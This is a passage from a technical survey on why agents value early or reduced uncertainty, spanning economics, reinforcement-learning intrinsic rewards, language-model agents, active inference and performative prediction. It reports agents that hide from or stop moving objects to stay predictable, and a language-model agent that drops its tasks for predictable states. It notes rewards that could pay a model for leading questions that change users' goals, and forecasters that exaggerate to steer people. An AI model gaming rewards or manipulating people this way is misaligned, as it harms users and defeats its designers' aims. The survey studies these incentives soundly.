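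If U₀ is the agent's utility when risk resolves gradually and U₀* its utility when all risk resolves next month, the timing premium is 1 − U₀/U₀*. To calculate the risk premium, Epstein and colleagues replace uncertain consumption in every period with its expected value. If the agent's utility from this certain consumption is Ū₀, the risk premium is 1 − U₀/Ū₀.

| Model of consumption growth | Elasticity | Relative risk aversion | Timing premium | Risk premium |
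|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant volatility | 1 | 7.5 | 20% | 38% |
| Constant volatility | 1 | 10 | 27% | 48% |
| Constant volatility | 1.5 | 7.5 | 23% | 48% |
| Constant volatility | 1.5 | 10 | 29% | 56% |
| Changing volatility | 1.5 | 7.5 | 24% | 48% |
| Changing volatility | 1.5 | 10 | 31% | 57% |

At an elasticity of 1.5, the agent would give up 23–31% of its consumption for news it cannot use, and 48–57% for a certain consumption path with the same averages. Once it had the news, it would still give up roughly a third of what remained to remove the risk. Forcing is therefore worth much more to this agent than observing, provided it can force consumption to its average at no cost.

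Epstein and colleagues attribute between two-thirds and three-quarters of the loss from risk to its late resolution, which seems too high. Their measure is the ratio of 1 minus the risk premium to 1 minus the timing premium. With these risk premiums, it would be about one half even if the timing premium were zero. The losses from late resolution and from the remaining risk multiply, so it makes more sense to compare their logarithms. Late resolution then accounts for 40–44% of the loss at an elasticity of 1.5.

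Most of the timing premium comes from persistence. When the elasticity is 1 and volatility is constant, Epstein and colleagues derive

timing premium = 1 − exp[(α/2) · β²σ²/(1 − β²) · (1 + k²β²/(1 − aβ)²)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of monthly shocks to consumption growth, k is the relative size of the shocks to the persistent component, and a is the share of that component that survives each month. With their values (β = 0.998, σ = 0.0078, k = 0.044, a = 0.979) and a relative risk aversion of 10, the formula gives a timing premium of 27%. Setting k to zero reduces it to under 7%. They find the same pattern in models of rare economic disasters, where the premium is 42% if the probability of disaster changes slowly over time and 22% if it is constant.

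Epstein and colleagues doubt that anyone would give up a quarter of their lifetime consumption to learn sooner something they can't use. They admit that this judgement rests on introspection, but economists also use introspection to rule out extreme risk aversion. Kreps and Porteus had suggested that early news might be valuable because of some planning problem that the model leaves out. Epstein and colleagues reply that a large sacrifice would need a more concrete explanation.

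Anxiety cannot justify a timing premium in this model, even though waiting for bad news is unpleasant and people may well pay to end their anxiety. Anxiety grows with the length of the wait, so an anxious agent would demand a larger premium for a distant gamble than for the same gamble when it is about to resolve. Its willingness to bear the gamble would change as the date approached, and it might abandon its own earlier plan. The preferences in the model rule out such changes of mind.

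A later calibration makes the difficulty worse, implying that the agent would pay 85% of its wealth for early news, according to *Horizon-Dependent Risk Aversion and the Timing and Pricing of Uncertainty* (Andries, Eisenbach and Schmalz, 2014). In the 2024 revision of their model, agents are less averse to distant risks than to near ones. Resolving everything next month turns distant risks into near ones, which makes early news less attractive. The timing premium falls close to zero, and the model still accounts for the high returns on shares. The drawback is that agents revise their plans for dividing their money among risky assets.

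Kubler and colleagues study an older alternative in which the agent first finds the certainty equivalent of each future date, as seen from today, and then combines these across dates. For the valve, using the harmonic mean for risk and simple addition for time, this rule gives 2.5 for both waiting and looking, and 3 for the half-open valve. The risk premium is 16.7% and the timing premium is zero, so this agent has a reason to force but not to observe.

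Agents of this kind may also fail to follow their own plans. Kubler and colleagues prove that, with constant elasticity and constant relative risk aversion, the agents' investment plans stay consistent if and only if the certainty equivalent of the return on the best portfolio does not depend on what has happened before, though it may change from period to period. Under this condition, the agent saves and invests exactly as an Epstein–Zin agent with the same elasticity and risk aversion would, so an observer who saw only their portfolios could not tell which of the two would pay for early news.

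### Replacing a bus engine

Lu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?*, reanalyse the decisions of Zuercher, a bus maintenance manager whom John Rust had studied in 1987. Each month, for each bus, Zuercher either paid a lump sum to replace the engine or kept it and faced maintenance costs that rose with its mileage. Lu and colleagues point out that replacing the engine has a sure cost now and resolves the uncertainty about engine failure earlier than keeping it would.

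Replacement is mainly forcing, because it changes what will happen to the bus without revealing how long the old engine would have lasted. Suppose the agent has 1 to consume tonight, and the engine yields 3 tomorrow if it runs and 1 if it fails, at even odds. A replacement costs 0.5 tonight and is sure to run. The harmonic-mean agent values replacement at 3.5 and keeping the engine at 2.5. Keeping the engine is worth 2.67 if the agent can inspect it for free but cannot act on the result. If the agent can also replace the engine when it is about to fail, the value rises to 3.73, but most of the gain over keeping the engine without inspecting it comes from using the information.

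The estimates suggest that Zuercher preferred late resolution. The evidence is weak, since Lu and colleagues can reject indifference to timing only at the 10% level (p = 0.097), and the standard error of their risk-aversion estimate is about five times the estimate. Their fitted model includes random mileage but no engine failures, so it doesn't directly test their point about failures. A manager who preferred late resolution might dislike a replacement that revealed bad news sooner, but would have less reason to dislike one that left little uncertainty.

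### What people pay for early news

A timing premium is hard to measure with money because people can use early news of their income to plan. In *Measuring preferences over the temporal resolution of consumption uncertainty*, Thomas Meissner and Philipp Pfeiffer had people make choices about real effort instead. On average, their subjects gave up around 5% of their total consumption to resolve all uncertainty immediately. In an earlier version (2017), they reported that this average came mainly from a minority who strongly preferred early news. Kubler and colleagues put the share of indifferent subjects at roughly 40%.

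The experimental average is far below the 23–31% in the asset-pricing model, but laboratory risks are much smaller and shorter than lifetime risks. A second comparison avoids this problem. Meissner and Pfeiffer measured each subject's risk aversion and elasticity separately and calculated the timing premium that Epstein and Zin's formula predicts. Kubler and colleagues report that the predicted and measured premiums were negatively correlated. So people do pay for early news, but apparently not for the reason the formula gives.

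Some people prefer not to resolve uncertainty early. Epstein and colleagues mention field studies in which many people chose not to learn the results of medical tests, even though they could have used the information. Lu and colleagues suggest that a preference for early news is more plausible when all the possible outcomes are good, and that fear and disappointment may make people put off hearing about a fatal disease.

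## What do agents do when they are rewarded for reducing uncertainty?

The agents discussed so far valued certainty, if at all, for its effect on what they would get. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and researchers can make certainty itself the reward. Four similar-sounding rewards of this kind each rank the options for the valve differently.

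To compare them, suppose the timer picks a new position at random each night for the following day, and that this goes on for a month. A lamp on the agent's desk lights whenever the valve is open. Each night the agent can do nothing (Wait) or read the sensor (Look). Alternatively, on the first night, it can weld the valve shut (Fix) or unplug the lamp (Hide) for the whole month. Write X for the valve's position the next day, Y for what the agent reads tonight, and O for everything it sees by the end of the next day. The rewards are:

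- Low surprise in observations: log₂ p(o) for each observation o, where p is the probability the agent gave it. The daily average is −H(O).
- Low remaining uncertainty: −H(X | Y).
- Information gain: I(X; Y).
- Low *visitation entropy*: −H(d), where d is the agent's nightly belief about the valve, averaged over the month.

| Option | Surprise in observations (lower is better) | Remaining uncertainty (lower is better) | Information gain (higher is better) | Visitation entropy (lower is better) |
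|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Look | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hide | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that avoids surprising observations has no reason to prefer Fix to Hide, and one that minimises remaining uncertainty has no reason to prefer Look to Fix. Information gain is the only objective that makes Look the single best choice, and visitation entropy is the only one that does so for Fix.

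Visitation entropy also penalises changes that the agent can predict. If the timer opened the valve on odd days and shut it on even days, an agent that knew this would have no uncertainty, but its visitation entropy would still be 1 bit. Rhinehart and colleagues point out that rewarding low visitation entropy gives an agent a reason to prevent predictable change, whereas an agent rewarded for being certain in its beliefs is indifferent to it.

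### When certainty and information gain agree

For any action a, the identity from the valve example gives

−H(X | Y, a) = I(X; Y | a) − H(X | a)

The left-hand side, the reward for low remaining uncertainty, equals the reward for information gain minus the outcome spread. If no action can change the outcome spread, the two rewards differ by a constant and rank every action the same way. Otherwise, the difference depends on the action, and the rankings can differ, as they do for Fix.

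Rhinehart and colleagues at one point call the two rewards equivalent, citing work on sensor management. The equivalence makes sense in sensor management, because pointing a radar at an aircraft doesn't make its flight more predictable, but it fails in their own experiments, where the agent can stop things from moving.

Some designers of language-model agents rely on the same condition. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards a model for asking useful questions. If g is the user's true goal, x the conversation so far, q the question and r the user's reply, the reward is

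log P(g | x, q, r) − log P(g | x)

The derivation assumes that the user's goal is fixed before the model asks anything, so all the reward comes from information. If a leading question changed what the user wanted, the same formula would reward that change. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026) trains a recommendation model and rewards it for the fall in entropy from before its turn to after the user's reply. The reward is the same whether a suggestion narrows the user's tastes or a question reveals them. This does not establish whether trained models exploit this.

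### Avoiding surprise in an unstable world

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) trained agents to avoid surprise. After each step, the agent's reward is the log-probability of the state it has reached, according to a simple statistical model of the states it has visited so far in the episode. The average surprise under any model is at least the true entropy of the states, so reducing it lowers an upper limit on that entropy. The policy also takes the model's current parameters as input, so the agent can learn to accept surprise now to make a place familiar later. In one test, set in a haunted house, the agent had to find randomly placed doors to reach a room that its pursuers couldn't enter.

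Berseth and colleagues expected such agents to do little in a stable environment, where nothing unexpected happens unless the agent acts. So they chose unstable environments, in which disorder builds up if the agent does nothing. In Tetris, pieces pile up. In two levels of the video game Doom, enemies throw fireballs. A simulated humanoid robot slides towards a cliff or has objects thrown at it. Without any task reward, the agents learned to clear rows, avoid damage and keep the robot on its feet.

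In most of these tests, the agent could see whatever was disturbing it, so it could not easily make its observations predictable without also making its situation predictable. One exception was the haunted house, where the agent avoided surprise by leaving its pursuers behind and did nothing to stop them.

### Watching, hiding and stopping

Rhinehart and colleagues wanted to know what happens when an agent sees only part of its world. They used three kinds of environment:

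- TwoRoom is a small grid with an empty room and a room of moving particles, which the agent can stop for good by tagging them. In the standard version, the agent sees 3×3 cells of a 5×5 grid with two particles. In the large version, it sees 5×5 cells of a 15×15 grid with five.
- In a three-dimensional room, a box bounces around, and the agent can freeze it or pin it against a wall.
- In a level of Doom, the agent stands at the centre of an arena and can turn and shoot at approaching monsters.

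The agent learns a model of the world from images and uses it to maintain a belief about the hidden state. Write qₜ for this belief, q̄ for the average of its beliefs so far in the episode, and pₜ for what the model predicted from the previous state and action. Rhinehart and colleagues compared these rewards:

| Name | Reward | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | −H(qₜ) | A belief with low entropy |
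| Infogain | KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ) | Observations that change the prediction |
| Niche creation | E[log q̄] under qₜ | Beliefs close to those it usually holds |
| IC2 | −KL(qₜ ‖ q̄) | The same, plus a bonus for the entropy of qₜ |

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also tested a reward for *empowerment* (the influence an agent's actions could have on its future observations), a version of SMiRL that treats the camera image as the state, and the sum of niche creation and infogain. For comparison, they added a random policy and an "oracle" with access to privileged information.

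An agent has no reason to stop the particles if its model doesn't represent them. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a separate policy to seek places where an ensemble of models disagreed, and used its experience to improve the world model. They trained each method three times from different random seeds and evaluated each result over 50 episodes. The table gives the averages, with control first and visibility second. Control is the share of particles stopped, the share of time the box was captured, or the number of monsters killed. Visibility is the share of particles in view, the share of time the box was in view, or the average number of monsters in view.

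| Reward | TwoRoom | Large TwoRoom | 3D room | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95%, 66% | 58%, 46% | 73%, 67% | 28.2, 0.94 |
| Niche creation + infogain | 92%, 94% | 67%, 50% | 84%, 88% | 0, 1.16 |
| Niche creation | 50%, 46% | 0%, 0% | 39%, 1% | 10.0, 0.75 |
| Certainty | 6%, 1% | 0%, 0% | 29%, 16% | 7.2, 0.92 |
| Infogain | 0%, 55% | 26%, 23% | 57%, 54% | 0.2, 1.15 |
| SMiRL | 25%, 27% | 11%, 9% | 46%, 20% | 7.6, 0.89 |
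| Empowerment | 0%, 46% | 0%, 0% | 49%, 22% | 16.2, 0.86 |
| Random policy | 61%, 28% | 27%, 14% | 54%, 16% | 14.2, 0.90 |
| Oracle | 98%, 91% | 89%, 46% | 95%, 96% | 28.0, 0.80 |

In the standard TwoRoom, the infogain agents watched particles without stopping them. They kept more than half of the particles in view but stopped none, although a random policy stops 61% of them by accident. In Doom, they turned until a monster was close, then swung the camera back and forth around it and almost never fired. A moving monster is hard to predict, so watching it keeps providing information, which would end if the agent killed it. In the other two environments, the infogain agents controlled objects about as much as the random policy did.

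Rhinehart and colleagues report that the SMiRL agents hid, and that in TwoRoom they often retreated to the empty room. The scores only partly support this description. The agents controlled less than the random policy in every environment, but they had the moving objects in view about as often as the random policy did. Other agents hid more clearly. The certainty agents saw 1% of the particles in the standard TwoRoom, and the niche-creation agents had the box in view 1% of the time.

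The certainty agents' behavior is puzzling because a reward for low remaining uncertainty should lead them to Look or Fix. One possible explanation is that the reward depends on a learned belief, and an agent can lower that belief's entropy by looking away because the model represents unseen particles badly.

The IC2 agents found the moving objects and stopped them, coming close to the oracle in the standard TwoRoom and in Doom. Rhinehart and colleagues present this as a success for minimising visitation entropy. The reward that minimises it most directly is niche creation, whose average over an episode is roughly −H(q̄), but agents trained on niche creation alone stopped fewer particles than the random policy. IC2 adds a bonus for uncertain beliefs, to encourage exploration. With exact beliefs, this bonus would remove the advantage of Fix. Under Wait and Hide, the agent's belief stays at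 even odds every day and never departs from its average, so IC2 scores all three options equally. In practice, however, the bonus helped a great deal. The experiments therefore show that a reward for low visitation entropy can produce forcing when something else drives the agent to explore. Each method had only three training runs, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

Rewarding agents for the sum of niche creation and infogain produced a compromise. In the 3D room, these agents pinned the box against a wall without freezing it, so it kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. They captured the box more of the time than the IC2 agents did, but its position varied more. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the remaining movement earned extra infogain reward.

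The valve example supports this. Its niche-creation reward is minus the outcome spread. Adding the information gain gives minus the remaining uncertainty, so Look and Fix tie again. An agent that keeps the box close and in view has little to gain by stopping it completely. In Doom, the information gain seems to have dominated the reward, and the agents killed nothing.

Forcing the world to be predictable can also lower an agent's reward at first. When an agent moved in to pin the box, its niche-creation and IC2 rewards fell, then rose once the box was trapped, so the manoeuvre was worthwhile only in a long enough episode. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that similar agents might trap or destroy living things.

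### Choosing between more surprise and less

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) compared an agent that minimises surprise with one that maximises it, and showed that their behaviour depends heavily on the environment. In a maze where nothing else moved, the minimiser stood still and the maximiser found the exit. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, the minimiser caught the butterflies, which stopped them from moving, and the maximiser left them alone.

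Their own agent chooses between the two rewards before each episode. If H is the entropy of the states it visited in an episode and H₀ is the average for an agent that acts at random, the choice earns a score of

|H − H₀| / H₀

An agent that moves the entropy far from H₀, in either direction, must have some control over it. The adaptive agent learned to maximise surprise in the maze and to minimise it in Tetris, where it lasted the full 200 steps.

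This score measures how much the agent changes the spread of outcomes and does not reward learning. It also makes the agent's treatment of the butterflies depend on what a random agent would do. When butterflies are crowded, a random agent catches many by accident, so the adaptive agent differs from it by avoiding them. When they are sparse, the adaptive agent differs by catching nearly all of them. In some simplified Atari games, such as Space Invaders and Seaquest, agents trained on the game's own score reached about the same entropy as random agents, so controlling entropy gave little guidance about how to play.

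These three studies used small networks in toy worlds. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, returned to the maze and the butterflies with a single reward, called PRIME, meant to produce both kinds of behaviour:

I(θ; s′) − λ E[H(s′ | θ)]

Here θ stands for the unknown rules of the environment, s′ is the next state, and λ is a weight. The first term rewards learning the rules, and the second penalises the randomness that remains even when the agent knows them. An agent with this reward should explore first and later prefer actions with predictable results.

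| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Random network distillation | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |

SMiRL fails in the maze, as its designers would expect in a stable environment. PRIME does well in both environments, but so does random network distillation, an older curiosity method that rewards an agent for reaching states where a trained network still predicts badly. The butterfly catches are weak evidence that PRIME's penalty on randomness leads to forcing. Furutanpey and Dustdar estimated the learning term by counting how often the agent had been in each situation, and the number of surviving butterflies was part of the situation. Each catch could therefore put the agent in a new situation, and they report that this was the main reason it caught butterflies. By the end of training,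 however, PRIME's success rate in the maze had fallen to 4%, because there was little left to learn there and reaching the exit earned no reward.

### Rewards that mistake variety for information

A reward intended to make an agent observe can also fail to do so. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proved this with a machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent chooses one of two permanent modes. In inspection mode, it learns immediately whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. In play mode, it doesn't get this information, but the display keeps showing random digits and colours in response to its button presses. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

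Inspection gives the agent everything that play does and more. The agent already knows the odds that govern the display, so if it inspected, it could still produce an equivalent sequence with dice. If it played instead, it could not recover the answer that inspection would have given, because an alarm that has been silent for any finite time could still ring later. This fits Viteri and colleagues' definition, under which one policy explores more than another if its experience can stand in for the other's but not the reverse.

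They then worked out the optimal policies for each reward. An agent rewarded for surprising observations always plays, however much it values the future. So does an agent rewarded for visiting rarely seen observations, as long as its rewards run for at least 64 steps. An agent rewarded for empowerment plays because its buttons still affect the digits. Some rewards based on changes in belief also have optimal policies that gather less information than they could. The undiscounted sum of information gains avoids this, at least when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability. These proofs concern optimal policies, so more training or a better learning algorithm would not remove the problem.

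### Language-model agents

Recent language-model agents train on several of these rewards. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) uses information gain to train an agent that either asks the user a question or checks its environment. The reward for a question is how much the answer raises the probability of the user's true goal, and the reward for a check is how much the result raises the probability of the correct next action. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that search for documents, and notes that a misleading document can make the realised gain negative. A perfect reasoner's gain can also be negative for a single observation, as it was when the sensor reading conflicted with the imperfect weld, but a language model may update so badly that it loses certainty on average.

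*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) studied a reward for predicting observations, which resembles the reward for low surprise. At each step, the agent predicted features of what it would see next and earned a small bonus when its predictions improved. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the runs that kept this bonus under the standard training method ended with prediction accuracy near 100% and task success near zero. The agents had settled into situations they could predict and stopped doing the tasks.

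The cause lay partly in the training method, which has the model attempt a task several times and scores each attempt relative to the group. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose every attempt fails, so that the rewards differ only by a bonus λsᵢ, where sᵢ is the improvement in prediction and λ a small weight. The relative score is then

λ(sᵢ − s̄) / (λσ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σ

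where s̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the improvements. The weight cancels, so a tiny bonus has as much effect as a large one. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and success ended at 1% or less each time. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of agents trained without the bonus. The reward for predictability did not improve on that level in any variant, but it was catastrophic only in combination with the scaling.

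Designers who want such agents to explore may use the opposite reward. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalises an agent each time an observation repeats. In an episode of fixed length, this is equivalent to rewarding the agent for each different observation, and fewer repeats allow a higher visitation entropy.

A language model can also reduce the entropy of its own answers by becoming more confident, without observing the world or making it more predictable. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), rewarding confidence can improve a model's reasoning if the model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and its confidence tracks correctness. Rewarding confidence for too long may make the model overconfident and worsen its reasoning.

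*Visual Latents Know More Than They Say* (2026) gives an example from a model that answers questions about images. After training with a confidence reward, the model got some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Most of these were calculations whose exact answer was not among the options. Before the training, the model hedged and chose the nearest option, which was often correct. Afterwards, it committed to a wrong one. The equivalent in the valve problem would be an agent that becomes sure the valve is shut without reading the sensor or touching the weld. The table of rewards has no row for such an agent because it covers only agents whose beliefs follow from evidence.

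### Expected free energy

*Active inference* is a theory from neuroscience, developed by Friston and others, in which an agent chooses the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*. This objective combines information gain with preferences about what the agent will observe. Write q(x | π) for the agent's prediction of the state x under a plan π, and p̃(o) for its preferences about observations o, expressed as probabilities. A preferred observation is one to which p̃ gives a high probability. In the form used by Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, expected free energy is

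G(π) = E[log q(x | π) − log p̃(o, x)]

where p̃(o, x) = p̃(o) q(x | o, π). Substituting this into the formula gives

−G(π) = E[log p̃(o)] + E[log q(x | o, π) − log q(x | π)]

The first term is the average preference for what the agent expects to see. The second is the information gain, measured as before from a belief that already takes the plan into account, so any reward for forcing must come through the preferences. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) notes that without a preference term, minimising expected free energy reduces to maximising information gain.

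In the valve example, suppose the agent's only observation is the state of the lamp tomorrow. An agent that waits gains 1 bit of information by learning the valve's position from the lamp. Welding the valve or unplugging the lamp yields no information. The table gives −G in bits for agents with different preferences, so higher values are better.

| Preference for a dark lamp | Wait | Weld shut | Weld open | Unplug the lamp |
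|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.8 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.32 |
| 0.9 | −0.74 | −0.15 | −3.32 | −0.15 |
| 0.1 | −0.74 | −3.32 | −0.15 | −3.32 |

An agent with even preferences waits for the lamp. An agent whose preference for darkness exceeds 0.8 would rather have a dark lamp than learn the valve's position, and it is indifferent between welding the valve and unplugging the lamp. An agent that strongly prefers light welds the valve open.

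The table also shows how much Friston's reply to the dark-room problem depends on preferences. The agent in the last row is the kind of creature Friston had in mind, since unplugging the lamp is among its worst options. The agent in the row above would stay in the room, even though its objective includes information gain. An animal's preferences come from its evolution and its body, but a designer has to supply a machine's preferences. Furutanpey and Dustdar make a similar point about SMiRL, which has no built-in preferences, so Friston's reply does not apply to it. SMiRL avoids the dark room only where the environment is unstable, and its 1% success rate in the maze is what the objection predicts.

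Hiding works here because the preferences concern observations. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines preferences over states instead. Its expected free energy is the sum of *risk*, the divergence of the predicted states from the preferred ones, and *ambiguity*, the average entropy of observations given the state. If the agent gives the shut position a preference of 0.9, welding the valve shut has a risk of 0.15 bits, while unplugging the lamp has a risk of 0.74 bits. Minimizing ambiguity leads the agent to places where its sensors work well. Da Costa and colleagues compare this to someone looking for lost keys under a streetlight because they can see there.

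Even so, an agent that minimises expected free energy may have no reason to seek information. Corva describes a result by Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries about *linear-Gaussian* models, in which the state changes by a linear rule, all noise follows a normal distribution, and actions only add to the state. For a single number x with predicted variance Σ and a sensor with noise variance R, the information gain is

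I(x; o | π) = ½ log₂(1 + Σ/R)

The predicted mean doesn't appear in this formula. A plan can change the mean but not Σ or R, so every plan yields the same information, and only the preferences distinguish between plans. A sequence of actions fixed in advance also can't make the state more predictable. It shifts the range of likely outcomes without narrowing it, so all such plans leave the same uncertainty.

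Corva shows that the incentive to seek information returns if the sensor's accuracy depends on the state. Suppose the predicted variance is 2, and the agent can stay at 0 or move to 2. If the noise variance is 1 everywhere, either choice yields 0.79 bits. If the noise variance is instead 1 + x², evaluated at the predicted position, staying yields 0.79 bits but moving yields only 0.24. Control theorists say that actions have a *dual effect* when they influence how well an agent can know the state. Koudahl and colleagues had found that actions which switch the rule governing the state can restore an incentive to explore, but only when the agent pursues information gain alone. Corva keeps that rule linear and changes only the sensor, so that the agent's position affects how well it can observe, as when a person walks up to a sign to read it.

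## When does a predictor gain by making its target easier to predict?

An agent that can weld a valve or pin a box can force an outcome directly. A model that only makes predictions can also influence outcomes, because people react to its predictions. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers fill it. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it shows the video prominently, and the visitor is more likely to watch it.

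The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that people's reactions to forecasts made economic forecasting impossible. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1. A forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low, so some forecast in that range must equal the outcome it produces.

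In machine learning, *performative prediction* occurs when deploying a model changes the data on which it is judged. Juan Perdomo and co-workers introduced the idea in 2020, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews later work.

### Learning and steering

Suppose a platform gives a probability q that a visitor will watch a certain video, and its error is the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 if the visitor watches, 0 if not). If the true probability is p, the expected error is

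(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the inaccuracy of the forecast, and the second is the variance of the outcome. If half of visitors watch, the best forecast is 50% and the expected error is 0.25.

The platform might discover that its visitors fall into two equal groups, one in which 80% watch the video and another in which 20% do. Forecasting for each group separately cuts the error to 0.16. Or the platform might move the video to the bottom of the page, where only 10% of visitors watch it. A forecast of 10% then has an error of 0.09, so moving the video looks better if we compare only the errors, even though the platform knows no more about its visitors than before.

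To separate these routes, write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying model θ, and Risk(θ, D) for the model's expected error on data D. The error that counts after deployment is the *performative risk*, PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)). Let φ be the model already in use. Adding and subtracting the new model's error on the present data gives

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing the first term *learning* and reducing the bracket *steering*. A model that distinguishes the two groups without changing what anyone sees has a learning term of 0.16 and a steering term of 0. The model that forecasts 10%, and so gets the video buried, has a learning term of 0.41, worse than the old model's 0.25. Its steering term is −0.32, for a total of 0.09.

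### Stability and optimality

A model is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model would on the data it produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that model produces. A model can gain by steering the data only under optimality, because the test for stability compares all models on the same data.

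The two can lead to very different forecasts. Suppose the platform gives the video a better position when the forecast is higher, so that if the forecast is q, the share of visitors who watch is 0.3 + 0.5q. The model in use forecasts 60%, and 60% watch.

| Forecast | Share who watch | Learning term | Steering term | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.28 | −0.06 | 0.22 |
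| 100% | 80% | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

The stable forecast is 60%, the only one that comes true. The optimal forecast is 100%, even though it is wrong by 20 percentage points, because making the outcome more lopsided lowers the expected loss by more than the error raises it. If the platform published 100% and then retrained on the results, it would forecast 80%, then 70%, then 65%, approaching 60%. Perdomo and co-workers proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is suitably smooth and curved.

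Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, stress that in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other. A firm can check stability with its current data, but to check optimality it must know how people would respond to models it has not deployed. Retraining only on the latest data therefore does not reward a model for steering people toward more predictable behavior. If a firm instead deploys several models to different users and keeps the one with the lowest live error, it does reward such steering, whether or not anyone intends it.

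Retraining can still end in a world that the model has made predictable. Suppose the platform promotes the video if the forecast is at least 50%, and 90% of visitors then watch it. Otherwise, the platform buries the video and 10% watch. Forecasts of 90% and 10% are both stable, each with an error of 0.09, and retraining reaches one of them in one step from any starting forecast.

Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, describe a more serious case, based on an Austrian employment service. An algorithm predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time, and caseworkers use the predictions to allocate places in training programmes. If they withhold the best programmes from people at high risk, those people stay unemployed and the predictions look accurate. Zezulka and Genin had found in Swiss data that high-risk workers were less likely to get the most effective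 programmes, even though they stood to benefit most. Self-fulfilling predictions make the outcome look inevitable, so their makers aren't alerted to a mistake, as they would be if the predictions defeated themselves.

### How a forecaster uses its influence

*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) derives the optimal forecast for a yes/no event whose probability changes linearly with the forecast. In the video example, raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the share of visitors who watch by half a point, which is just enough to make the most extreme forecast optimal. If it raises the share by only 0.3 points, so that the share is 0.42 + 0.3q for a forecast q, the optimal forecast is 67.5% and 62.25% of visitors watch. The stable forecast is still 60%.

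When people react against a forecast, as drivers do, an accurate forecast pulls the outcome towards even odds and makes it harder to predict. The optimal forecaster moves its forecast towards 50% to weaken the reaction. A forecaster that ignores the feedback can do more harm. If the share is 0.8 − 0.5q, where q is the forecast, and it forecasts 60%, the true share drops to 50% and the error is 0.26. The optimal forecast of 52.5% has an error just under 0.249.

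Tsoy and colleagues also consider a forecaster judged before people have had time to react. It does best to be honest if it makes only one forecast, but if it makes two and cares equally about both, it has a reason to exaggerate the first. With the original response of 0.3 + 0.5q, it forecasts 66.7% when the true figure is 60%. This raises the next figure to 63.3%, which it then forecasts honestly. The first error rises from 0.240 to 0.244, but the second falls to 0.232.

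### Performative power

How much a predictor can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Power*, define a firm's *performative power* over a population U as

P = sup over f of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what person u does now, z_f(u) is what they would do if the firm took action f, and dist measures how far apart the two are. The formula averages this distance over the population and takes the largest average that any available action could produce.

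They prove that a firm which only learns from present data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the optimum, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. A firm with no power (P = 0) therefore gains nothing by steering. For a powerful firm, the bound may be too loose to be useful. In the video example, a forecast of 0% would cut the share who watch from 60% to 30%, so P is at least 0.3. With L equal to 1, the bound is at least 1.2, but squared error cannot exceed 1 and the actual gain from steering is 0.04.

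Performative power also measures something different from outcome spread. Someone who can rewire the valve's timer to reverse its settings has the largest possible performative power, even though the rewiring leaves the spread unchanged. A platform's performative power therefore measures how much it could change its users' behavior, but not whether the change would make them easier to predict.

In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly has the most power, because its users will put up with burdens as large as the value they get from the service. Personalised predictions increase this power and outside options reduce it, so that two firms offering perfect substitutes have none.

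### What field studies have measured

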